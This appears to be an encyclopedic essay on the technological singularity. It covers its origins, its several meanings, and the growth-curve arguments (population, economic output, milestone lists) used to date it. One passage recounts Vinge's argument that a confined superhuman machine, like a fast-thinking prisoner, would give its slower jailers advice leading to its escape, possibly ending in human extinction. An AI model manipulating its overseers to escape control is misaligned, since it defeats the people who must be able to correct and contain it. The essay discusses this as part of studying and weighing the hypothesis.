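# The technological singularity: the case for a dated acceleration and the danger argued to come before it

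## What does the singularity hypothesis claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which self-accelerating technology makes the human future radically different or unpredictable. According to the hypothesis, each technical advance helps produce the next, so development keeps speeding up. Within the foreseeable future, the pace would become too fast, or the results too strange, for human life to continue in its present form. In most versions, machines more intelligent than people play the main role. Some who accept the hypothesis also argue that the last years before the singularity would be the most dangerous in history.

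In 2026 several prominent technologists announced that the singularity had arrived. The founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors in August that the world had entered it on 1 January. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collected similar statements from Elon Musk, from Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, and from Jack Clark, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic. The word "singularity" covers several claims, so nobody can check such statements without knowing which one the speaker means.

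### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanisław Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. History seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The recollection is a single sentence in Ulam's wording and does not mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function settles towards no limit, not even infinity. If von Neumann meant the term strictly, it suits an unpredictable future better than one of very large growth.

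The idea that machines would surpass people has a separate origin. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and eventually take control. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for this, first in 1959 and then at more length in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which became the standard reference.

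Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

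Good's argument depends mostly on how he defines the machine. A machine that outperforms people at everything also outperforms them at designing machines, which is hard to dispute. But his explosion also requires each new generation to arrive quickly and to improve on its predecessor by as much as that predecessor improved on people, and the definition guarantees neither. Good did not regard the prospect chiefly as a threat. His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

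Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, as he recalled in an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, and he put the idea into print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He compared the arrival of such intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which no outside observer can see into. The idea also posed a problem for him as a novelist, because a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. In the same interview, Vinge said that he and von Neumann both expected an unknowable situation, but that von Neumann attributed it to technological progress in general, while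 he attributed it to the creation of something smarter than a human being.

The best-known version of the hypothesis comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose bestseller appeared in 2005. In the first chapter, reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil expects growth rates to become so steep before the middle of this century that they will look vertical, and human thinking to merge with the technology. He bases his case on long exponential trends and supports it with charts of historical milestones and a series of dated forecasts.

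### Vinge's argument

The fullest early statement is a paper that Vinge wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. It begins with four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that "wake up" and exceed human intelligence;
- large computer networks that do the same, together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
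- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge thought the routes that build on people probably easier than pure AI, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved.

The argument starts from computer hardware, which has improved along a steady curve for decades. At least the first three routes depend on hardware, so one of them should succeed within about thirty years. If a machine can equal a human, a better one will follow soon after. A greater intelligence will speed up progress, and because it can help create a still greater one, the next step will take even less time. Vinge supported this with an analogy. Animals adapt roughly at the speed of natural selection, which works through trials in the world, while people can run trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such trials much faster still would be as far ahead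 of us as we are of animals, and Vinge wrote that at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

He added that nobody could prevent it. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, he argued, so a country that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also doubted that confining the machine would work. He compared it to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find advice to give the jailers that happened to lead to escape. He counted human extinction among the possible results.

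The step from hardware to intelligence is a weak point in the argument, as Vinge recognised. In 1993 he allowed that single neurons might compute far more than most people assumed, which could leave the computers of the day ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, people would fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. In notes from 2003, printed with the essay in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he wrote that he had come to consider the strongest objection to be that the hardware might be ample but nobody able to organise it into a superhuman mind. He also proposed a half-serious law that the best possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Under that law, exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in what the software can do.

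The 2003 notes also loosened the claim about speed. A "hard takeoff" would take a few hundred hours, and a "soft takeoff" would take decades or perhaps more than a century. Vinge thought planning had a real chance only in the soft case. Someone who expects a century-long transition agrees with the 1993 essay about where things are going, but hardly at all about what living through it would be like.

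### Three claims under one word

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people had mashed several theories into "Singularity paste", and he separated three. The first, accelerating change, holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The second is the intelligence explosion, Good's loop in which minds build better minds. The third, which Yudkowsky called the event horizon, holds that the future after smarter-than-human intelligence will differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong form holds that nobody can predict that future at all. Writers have never settled on one of these meanings. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, uses the word for the intelligence explosion in *The Singularity*.

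Any of the three claims can hold while the other two fail. For example, human engineers could keep improving their tools, and output could double every twenty years and later every fifteen, without any machine ever designing its own successor. Change would then accelerate without an intelligence explosion, and statisticians could forecast much of it.

An intelligence explosion does not require a history of acceleration. Technology could advance slowly for a century until one machine became good enough to redesign itself. The results need not be wholly unforeseeable either. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim that they would be with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it did. That is true, but a spectator could still predict who would win without being able to predict any of the moves.

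Unpredictability can also arise without superintelligence or accelerating growth. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed the field in a conference paper, *An overview of models of technological singularity*. One model he covers, by Hamacher, describes an ordinary market in which supply and demand set price and quantity in turn, round after round. For some supply and demand curves the system is chaotic. Small errors in an observer's knowledge of the present grow exponentially, so forecasts beyond some date are worthless.

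The modest versions of the three claims support one another, as Yudkowsky noted, but the bold versions conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that the future is predictable and that the new minds won't change the speed of progress. An advocate who uses a smooth curve to date the singularity, but expects an intelligence explosion to cause its dramatic effects, needs to explain how the two are compatible.

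Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature. Besides the three above, they include self-improving technology, in which better tools speed up the making of better tools whether or not anyone gets smarter. Another is the emergence of superintelligence, which requires no acceleration. If machine ability rises in a straight line while human ability stays the same, machines will eventually reach the human level, and observers who paid little attention to differences among machines below that level will experience the crossing as a leap. Other writers mean a phase transition, a shift to a new form of organisation such as posthuman successors or a global superorganism. Another meaning is a "complexity disaster", in which increasingly dense connections raise both the rewards of growth and its instability until a crisis forces the system onto a different course.

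Two of the nine meanings fit poorly with the others. One treats technological progress as an S-shaped curve and the singularity as its inflexion point, the moment of fastest change, after which progress slows. That moment may already have passed, since one study in Sandberg's review fitted such a curve to discoveries in physics and put its centre at 1925. Yudkowsky objected that this definition comes with no argument, because nothing in particular follows from a moment being the fastest. The other meaning is infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find plausible.

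### How the dates stand in December 2026

Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and they did not. His mistake is a reason to doubt his judgment of the pace of progress, but it doesn't weaken his case, because no step in the argument depends on a date.

Vinge made two dated predictions, and only the first has expired. In the abstract of his essay, he predicted "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, with the end of the human era shortly after. Thirty years from the symposium was March 2023, when no machine surpassed people across the board. One could still defend the prediction by saying that the means existed by then without the machine, but hardly anything could count against a reading that generous. Vinge was more careful in the body of the essay. The writer Charles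 Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so Vinge named fixed years. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. In 2003 he still called that range reasonable. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a talk, kept to the same schedule and described the singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future.

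On the loosest definition of the singularity, there is a fair case that it has already begun. Clark told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October that convincing evidence of it had appeared this year, and defined it as AI driving science so fast that humans struggle to keep up. Mathematics is among the main examples in the text of the speech (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). That same month, Kahn reports, OpenAI released 722 papers by an AI model on more than 370 open mathematical problems, and mathematicians expected to need months or even years to work through the proofs. Within mathematics, that fits Clark's definition almost exactly. Stripe's evidence is weaker. New sign-ups rose by half in a year, and the number of companies incorporating through its service more than doubled. This shows that people are founding businesses faster, but it has no bearing on whether minds are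 building better minds.

Good's definition requires much more, superiority at every intellectual activity, and no public system meets it. Altman still speaks of models much smarter than people as something to come. In July he agreed that the singularity was here. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that on a podcast in December he placed humanity "on the eve" of it. These two statements would contradict each other if the singularity had an agreed threshold.

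### The curves behind a date

A prediction that the singularity will come in a particular year usually rests on the shape of a growth curve. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time is constant. In doubly exponential growth the exponent itself grows exponentially: doublings come faster and faster, yet the quantity is finite at every date, however remote. Hyperbolic growth follows the formula

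N = C / (T − t)

where N is the quantity, t the present date, T a fixed future date and C a constant that sets the scale. As t approaches T the divisor shrinks towards zero and N grows without limit. T is a finite-time singularity, a date at which the formula gives an infinite value.

If C = 100 and T = year 100, then N is 1 in year 0, with 100 years left. It reaches 2 in year 50, with 50 years left, 4 in year 75, with 25 left, and 8 halfway through year 87, with 12.5 left. N doubles each time the remaining years halve, so the doublings take 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, then 6.25, and infinitely many of them fit within the century. The growth rate also climbs, from 1% a year at the start to 2% in year 50, 10% in year 90 and 100% in year 99. It is always proportional to N, whereas an exponential has a constant growth rate.

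Here is that hyperbola beside examples of the other three curves, all of which start at 1 and reach 2 in year 50:

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 90 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 99 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 100 |
| 100 | 3 | 4 | 8 | no value |
| 150 | 4 | 8 | 128 | no meaning |

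The doubly exponential column shows 2 raised to the power (2^(t/50) − 1). For the first fifty years it stays within half a per cent of the hyperbola. Historical records of population and output are far less accurate than that, so a researcher with data from only those fifty years could not tell whether the curve reaches infinity in year 100 or always stays finite.

Kurzweil's version has no finite-time singularity. He writes that growth rates will, strictly speaking, stay finite, and that the trend is reaching the "knee of the curve", where it becomes noticeable. But an exponential has no knee, since its shape is the same at every stage and the position of the apparent bend depends on the graph's vertical scale. A date for Kurzweil's singularity therefore has to come from some threshold that the curve will cross, such as the computing power of a brain. In an exchange that Sandberg quotes,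 Kurzweil thought the data might justify a double exponential but tentatively ruled out anything faster, because he thought infinite information was unlikely.

A hyperbolic formula must stop holding before T, but it may describe the preceding decades very well. In the example, the quantity in year 99 is 100, an ordinary number. In year 101 the formula gives minus 100, which is nonsense for a population or an economy. Physicists treat the singularities in theories of gravity in much the same way, as marks of where the theory ceases to apply. Many people instead dismiss hyperbolic models altogether because nothing real becomes infinite, and economists have even chosen their equations to exclude the possibility. Sandberg thinks this goes too far, and the arithmetic in the example supports him.

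Believing in a hyperbolic trend thus means accepting that growth will leave the curve at some time before T, not that it will become infinite. The break could come when N is 10 or when it is 1,000, and the formula doesn't determine which. It also doesn't determine whether a plateau, a collapse or some new kind of growth comes next. T is the latest date to which the old trend could last. Predicting superhuman machines in year T requires a further argument about what was driving the growth.

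## Do population and economic output point to a date?

The best-known date to come out of a hyperbola is Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed. Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois obtained it from world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958. With N as the number of people and t as the year, they found

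N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is nearly a simple hyperbola, N = C / (T − t), with T late in 2026. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

Students of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, because individuals compete for the same food. This assumption works well for fruit flies in milk bottles. The three engineers supposed that people, who can talk to one another, instead form coalitions against nature, so a larger population grows at a higher rate. Their only evidence for this cause was that the curve derived from it fit the population data.

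They also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date with the same equation. Using the population evidence of their day, Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The equation is less accurate about the past, placing the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

The exact day, a Friday the 13th and von Foerster's 115th birthday, was a joke, since the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way. The warning was serious. The engineers argued that technology had always made it possible to feed more people and would do so for at least three more generations, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". The date assumed that nothing would change. To prevent that outcome, they wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would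 hold the population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half, or little more than two children per family.

Here are the formula's values beside the actual population, in billions:

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people. The formula had roughly held for two thousand years, but it failed within a decade of its publication, much earlier than the table suggests, and the failure didn't show in the population totals for a quarter of a century. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) notes that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula required only 1.7% in 1968, so population was for a while growing faster than predicted. Growth slipped below the formula's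 rate during the 1970s, but the lead from earlier years kept the total above the curve for two more decades. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms, 2010) found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, but that the data no longer supported the model by the time of the paper.

### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer replaced the engineers' guess about coalitions with a testable mechanism that joined two old ideas into a loop.

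The first comes from Thomas Malthus: technology limits population. Kremer wrote total output as

Y = A × p^α

where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is less than 1, because land is fixed and doubling the number of farmers doesn't double the harvest. When income per person is above some subsistence level, population grows until income falls back to that level. Better technology therefore leaves people no richer in the long run, only more numerous. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

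The second idea is that population drives technology. Each person has some small chance of inventing something, and once an idea exists everyone can use it at no further cost of invention. Twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, so the growth rate of A is g × p, where g stands for research productivity per person. Putting the two together gives

growth rate of p = [g / (1 − α)] × p

A population twice as large grows twice as fast, which is the plain hyperbola again.

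Kremer first tested this on 37 estimates of world population going back a million years. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as it should under the model. Population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. That share fell to 62% when he gave long periods more weight than short ones, though the slope hardly changed.

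World history is a single case, however, and many things increased along with population. Kremer's second test compares several cases. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island off from one another. If they began with similar technology and similar population densities, the larger regions had more people, and so should have had more ideas and pulled ahead. These are his figures for about 1500, just after Columbus restored contact:

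| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australia had hunters and gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last people on Flinders Island died out some four thousand years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if population had no effect on technology, the four regions where people survived would have a one in 24 chance of falling into this order.

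That calculation assumes that nothing else about a large landmass helps technology, but a bigger continent probably also has more kinds of plants and animals worth domesticating, which might help too. The model also fits the quantities less well than the ranking. To reach the Old World's density by 1500, growth in the model must respond to population more than six times as strongly as it did in Kremer's world regressions. Even then, the model gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, against an estimated 0.36. Kremer blamed poor early population figures and differences in land, but allowed that the simple equations might be at fault. The isolated regions are decent evidence that more people produce more ideas, but much weaker evidence for the exact hyperbola needed to calculate a date.

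### How the loop broke

The simple model assumes that population adjusts instantly to whatever technology can support. Kremer's fuller version allows for the time populations need to grow. While technology improved slowly, population kept up and income stayed near subsistence. As technology improved faster, population lagged behind and people began to get richer. At first greater wealth meant faster population growth, but beyond a certain income people have fewer children. Economists' explanations include the higher value of parents' time and greater spending on each child's education. Population growth then falls while technology continues to improve.

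Worldwide, the average number of children per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20, about as far as von Foerster and colleagues had hoped. In Kremer's account, the acceleration ended through its own success, without famine or a shortage of space. He wrote a quarter of a century after the peak, so he was explaining the break, not predicting it, but his explanation uses the same loop that produced the hyperbola.

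More people presumably still have more ideas, but more output no longer produces more people. The effect on technology depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Kremer took up a proposal by the economist Charles Jones, in which each advance makes the next proportional improvement harder. Under that proposal, technology grows at a steady rate only if population keeps growing, and its growth slows if population levels off.

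### The same curve in economic output

Population stopped accelerating, but an economy can also grow by making each person richer. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, therefore studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) puts it at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so for most of history gross world product closely follows population. Roodman also took his early population figures from the same source as Kremer, so the new evidence comes from the last two centuries.

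His model can be written informally as

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ covers losses such as wear and forgotten skills. The exponent B matters most. At B = 0 growth is exponential. At B = 1 the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, as in Kremer's simple model. Any value above zero produces a finite-time singularity. Roodman estimated 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raised the growth rate by almost half.

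The shocks are his main technical advance. Earlier authors drew a smooth curve and treated the gaps between it and the data as errors. In Roodman's model a plague or a lucky invention changes all later growth, so he could simulate thousands of alternative histories. In one of them output explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. He had hoped that randomness would make the singularity possible rather than inevitable. Starting from output in 2019, however, output reaches infinity in 2047 in the median simulation, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that it never does is about one in 10^69.

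That last number assumes that the model is right, so it isn't evidence for the model. The date depends on the choice of data. Adding Roodman's estimates from before 10,000 BC moves it to 2041, or to 2060 if he also uses yearly figures instead of one per decade after 1950. The same method applied to population alone gives 2175. More awkwardly, the median date was 2031 when Roodman stopped his series in 2000, so adding nineteen years of data made it sixteen years later.

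The errors also form a pattern, which they shouldn't if the shocks are random. Roodman himself reports that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was far above what the model predicted from earlier data, and that since 1960 output has sat lower and lower in the predicted range.

Roodman's better argument comes from theory. Textbook models produce steady growth because economists assume that technology and the workforce grow at constant rates, for reasons outside the model. When he let output feed back into every input, steady growth became all but impossible, and the simulated economy either took off or decayed. Acceleration therefore needs less special explanation than steady growth. Yet American output per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 1.7% a year since 1820, and Roodman concedes that no equally simple theory explains this. When he added natural resources that production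 uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He treats the model's infinite output in 2047 as a sign that the economy's long-run path is unstable in one direction or the other, not as a literal forecast.

### Separate eras instead of one curve

The economist Robin Hanson read much the same record as a few long periods, each with its own constant doubling time. In a paper that he revised in 2000, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted world product over two million years with three such modes. He added the growth of animal brains as a possible predecessor:

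| Mode | Doubling time | Faster than the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

Hanson's version had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Hanson's version should fit better because it has more adjustable numbers.

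Hanson then asked what a fourth economic mode would look like if it sped up growth by as much as the earlier ones. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by each of the three earlier speedup ratios gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The timing is much less certain. If the economy had grown by as much in the current mode as in the earlier ones before the next began, the next would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions gave dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson thought a dramatic change was likely within the century, although he wrote in the abstract of another version that the pattern only "weakly" suggests a new mode.

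"Weakly" seems right to me, because the evidence is three ratios, one of which compares brains with economies. Their agreement is striking, but three numbers can agree by luck. The industrial doubling time is also partly a projection. In Hanson's preferred model, the world was still moving gradually into the industrial mode, and the industrial part of the economy would overtake the older part in 2020. The model implies world growth of about 5.5% a year around that date. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year.

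### Are the early figures good enough?

Choosing between Hanson's eras and a hyperbola requires population figures from before 1500. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced those figures to their sources. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also fitted the population series up to 1700 with a flexible exponent, like Roodman's B, and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which means exponential growth, so even at face value the figures don't show that growth was accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. He concluded that a single jump in the growth rate around that time would explain the record at least as well as a hyperbola.

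In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that population growth must have sped up at some point. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would mean a 13,000-fold increase, which is far too much. But Christiano granted that the argument is fragile. If the figure for AD 1 is off by half and population only doubled by 1500, the earlier increase would be about a hundredfold, which is quite believable.

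Christiano didn't think the poor data helped the rival view. He argued that when data are bad, people should fall back on whatever they found plausible beforehand, and he found one continuous, noisy acceleration simpler than several eras with separate growth rates. Garfinkel replied that farming and industrial societies differ in too many ways for one equation to cover both, and he listed energy, transport, education, finance and organised research among the differences. Christiano thought the length of the list was a problem, because anyone who relies on it has to explain why so many things changed at once. Garfinkel thought they did change together, perhaps in a chain reaction, and ended by rating the two accounts about equally plausible.

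In the same discussion, Roodman pointed out that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, while any B above zero leads to a singularity. This is correct, but Garfinkel's range also includes zero, so the early data still don't show that B is above zero. Roodman also accepted that growth may accelerate in episodes, but observed that Hanson's pattern leads to a singularity too if it continues. After an era in which the economy doubles in weeks, the next could arrive within days, with the economy doubling in seconds.

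Garfinkel is more convincing about the quality of the data, and that is enough to undermine the dates. A fitted hyperbola gives a date, T, but if growth instead jumped once or twice in the past, the record can't be used to predict when, or whether, it will jump again. His objection does not cast doubt on the large rise in growth rates after 1700, however, so it gives no reason to treat today's rate as permanent.

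### Could AI labour restore the loop?

The population loop broke because people stopped having more children as they got richer. AI systems that could do people's work would offer another way to turn output into workers, since a company could spend its earnings on more computers to run more copies. A reader commenting on *1960 The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, a popular essay about von Foerster's curve, argues that human population growth is no longer the main constraint if AI systems can copy themselves.

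Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, takes seriously the possibility of explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year. He argues that theories in which the economy generates its own technology, combined with the fall in birth rates, can explain both ten thousand years of acceleration and the steady growth of income per person in the richest countries over the past 150 years. A related post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, argues that if ideas get harder to find, even steady growth needs an exponentially growing population, so it is unsurprising that growth hasn't sped up since 1880. The same models would allow superexponential growth if more output again led to more "people".

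Roodman illustrates how quickly this can build up with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output per year. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input, so all four double. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The next generation adds four units to each input, which triples them and raises output ninefold to 36. In the generation after that, each input goes from 6 to 42 and output rises 49-fold. This result requires labour to grow along with the other inputs, and human labour stopped responding to output in this way in the 1960s.

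The historical record supports this argument in two ways. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions suggests that the number of minds affects the pace of invention, and the long rise in growth rates makes it unwise to assume that growth can't exceed 2% or 3% a year. But all the minds in the record were human, so neither finding shows that an AI worker would add as much to research as a person does, or that no step of research would need people.

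If AI restarted the loop, the old curve still could not date the explosion. Its value of T depends on how quickly human populations responded to better harvests and how often people had useful ideas. With AI labour, the timing would depend on what a copy costs to run, how fast manufacturers can build the hardware and how much useful research each copy does. None of these quantities appears in the population or output figures, so if an AI-driven explosion came in 2047, the match with Roodman's curve would be a coincidence.

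## Do lists of historical milestones point to a date?

Another historical argument for a date is based on the timing of events rather than on estimates of population or output. Its supporters list the greatest turning points since the Big Bang or the origin of life and observe that the gaps between them have shrunk from billions of years to decades. If the gaps keep shrinking in the same proportion, they vanish on a date that anyone can calculate.

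### Kurzweil's law and his two dates

Ray Kurzweil made this argument famous. His "law of accelerating returns", set out in a 1999 book, holds that evolutionary systems, including technology, tend to change at an exponentially increasing rate. He argued that each advance supplies better tools for making the next, and that when one technology nears its limits, people invent another that continues the progress. In a 2001 essay he concluded that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

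For computers, Kurzweil turned the law into a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V the computing power that a dollar buys and N the amount people spend on computing, with a and b as constants:

V = a × W

yearly growth of W = b × N × V

If spending stays the same, knowledge grows exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, knowledge grows doubly exponentially.

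Kurzweil's dates come from this computing trend, not from his lists of milestones. He expected machines to routinely pass for people in conversation by 2029. He put the singularity in 2045, and calculated that the machine intelligence created in that year alone would be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence of 2005.

Assessments of Kurzweil's record differ. In 2010 he counted 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, found the 2009 predictions about evenly divided between right and wrong, and in 2020 they judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 to be plainly false. One of the false predictions was that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019, when the world average was about 73. His prediction that machines would pass for human in conversation by 2029 looks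 much more reasonable in late 2026 than it did in 1999, but his 2045 date for the singularity depends on a longer extrapolation, and his longer-range predictions have done worse.

### Two independent lists

Kurzweil's 2005 book also contains several charts of milestones, one called "Countdown to Singularity". Each point on a chart shows how long ago an event happened and how much time passed before the next one. The points fall close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

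The data behind one of these charts came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and professional forecaster. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes collecting 302 events from fifteen timelines. He sorted them into time bins that widen further into the past and took the peaks as 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He acknowledged weaknesses in the data. Only twelve of the timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and a biology professor had posted one of the sources online as a class assignment.

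Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, compiled a separate list at about the same time. His 20 "biospheric revolutions" start with the origin of life four billion years ago and end with the collapse of the Communist bloc. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history mathematically at HSE University in Moscow, printed both lists in full (Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*). Here are the most recent parts, with Modis's figures converted into calendar years:

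| Modis | Date | Panov | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 9000 BC | Neolithic revolution | 10,000–7000 BC |
| Wheel, writing | 2900 BC | First states, written language | 4000–3000 BC |
| Democracy, Buddha | 437 BC | Empires, new thinkers | 800–500 BC |
| Zero, fall of Rome | AD 560 | Start of the Middle Ages | AD 400–630 |
| Printing, scientific method | 1461 | Printing, manufacture | 1450–1550 |
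| Industrial Revolution | 1775 | Steam and electricity | 1830–1840 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 1900 | – | – |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | Information revolution | 1950 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | Collapse of the Communist bloc | 1991 |

### Fitting a curve to the gaps

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned each gap into a rate. If a hundred years pass before the next milestone, the rate is one-hundredth of a milestone per year. For Modis's list, without the Big Bang, he found

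milestones per year = 2.05 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. In 1829, with 200 years left, the formula gives about one milestone per century. In AD 29 it gives one per millennium, and two million years ago one per million years. The fit has an R² of 0.9989, meaning that the formula accounts for 99.89% of the variation in the rates, measured on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil had called the trend exponential, but this is a hyperbola, with a finite-time singularity in 2029.

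Korotayev got almost the same result from Panov's list, 1.89 divided by the number of years left before 2027, with an R² of 0.9991. Von Foerster's population equation has the same shape and gives nearly the same date. Korotayev considered the shared shape significant but attributed much of the agreement on the year to coincidence.

Panov had calculated a different date from his own list. He found that each phase of history was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before. The lengths of phases that shrink like this add up to a finite total, which put the end of his series in 2004. Panov fitted the dates of the events, and Korotayev fitted the gaps between them. The choice matters because only the last few events, in a list covering billions of years, have any influence on the date. Moving the singularity by 25 years changes its distance from the invention of agriculture by about a quarter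 of one per cent, but changes its distance from 1991 enormously. Panov's last gap, the 41 years from 1950 to 1991, would by itself put the end of the series in about 2016. The same list therefore supports 2004, 2016 and 2027.

### A turning point instead of an explosion

Korotayev thinks the calculated date, 2027 or 2029, marks roughly where a long acceleration in technological and social development turns into a long deceleration, not an explosion. He thinks this development has already begun to slow down, and he points to world population, which stopped following the same kind of curve half a century before the date in its formula. The fit itself can't show this, so his conclusion depends on the comparison with population and on other studies that report slower economic and scientific growth in recent decades.

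Modis reached a similar conclusion from his own list. He defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the milestones on the list are equally important, then the change each one brings is

change = constant / years to the next milestone

which is Korotayev's rate under another name. Modis numbered the milestones in order and fitted two curves to the changes. On the exponential curve, each milestone brings about twice as much change as the one before, so each gap is half as long. This produces infinitely many milestones by about 2023, so an exponential in the number of milestones is a hyperbola in calendar time. The other curve is the slope of a logistic or S-shaped curve, which rises like the exponential at first, reaches a peak and then falls. Modis preferred it because natural growth that looks exponential always turns out,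 in his view, to be the early part of an S-curve.

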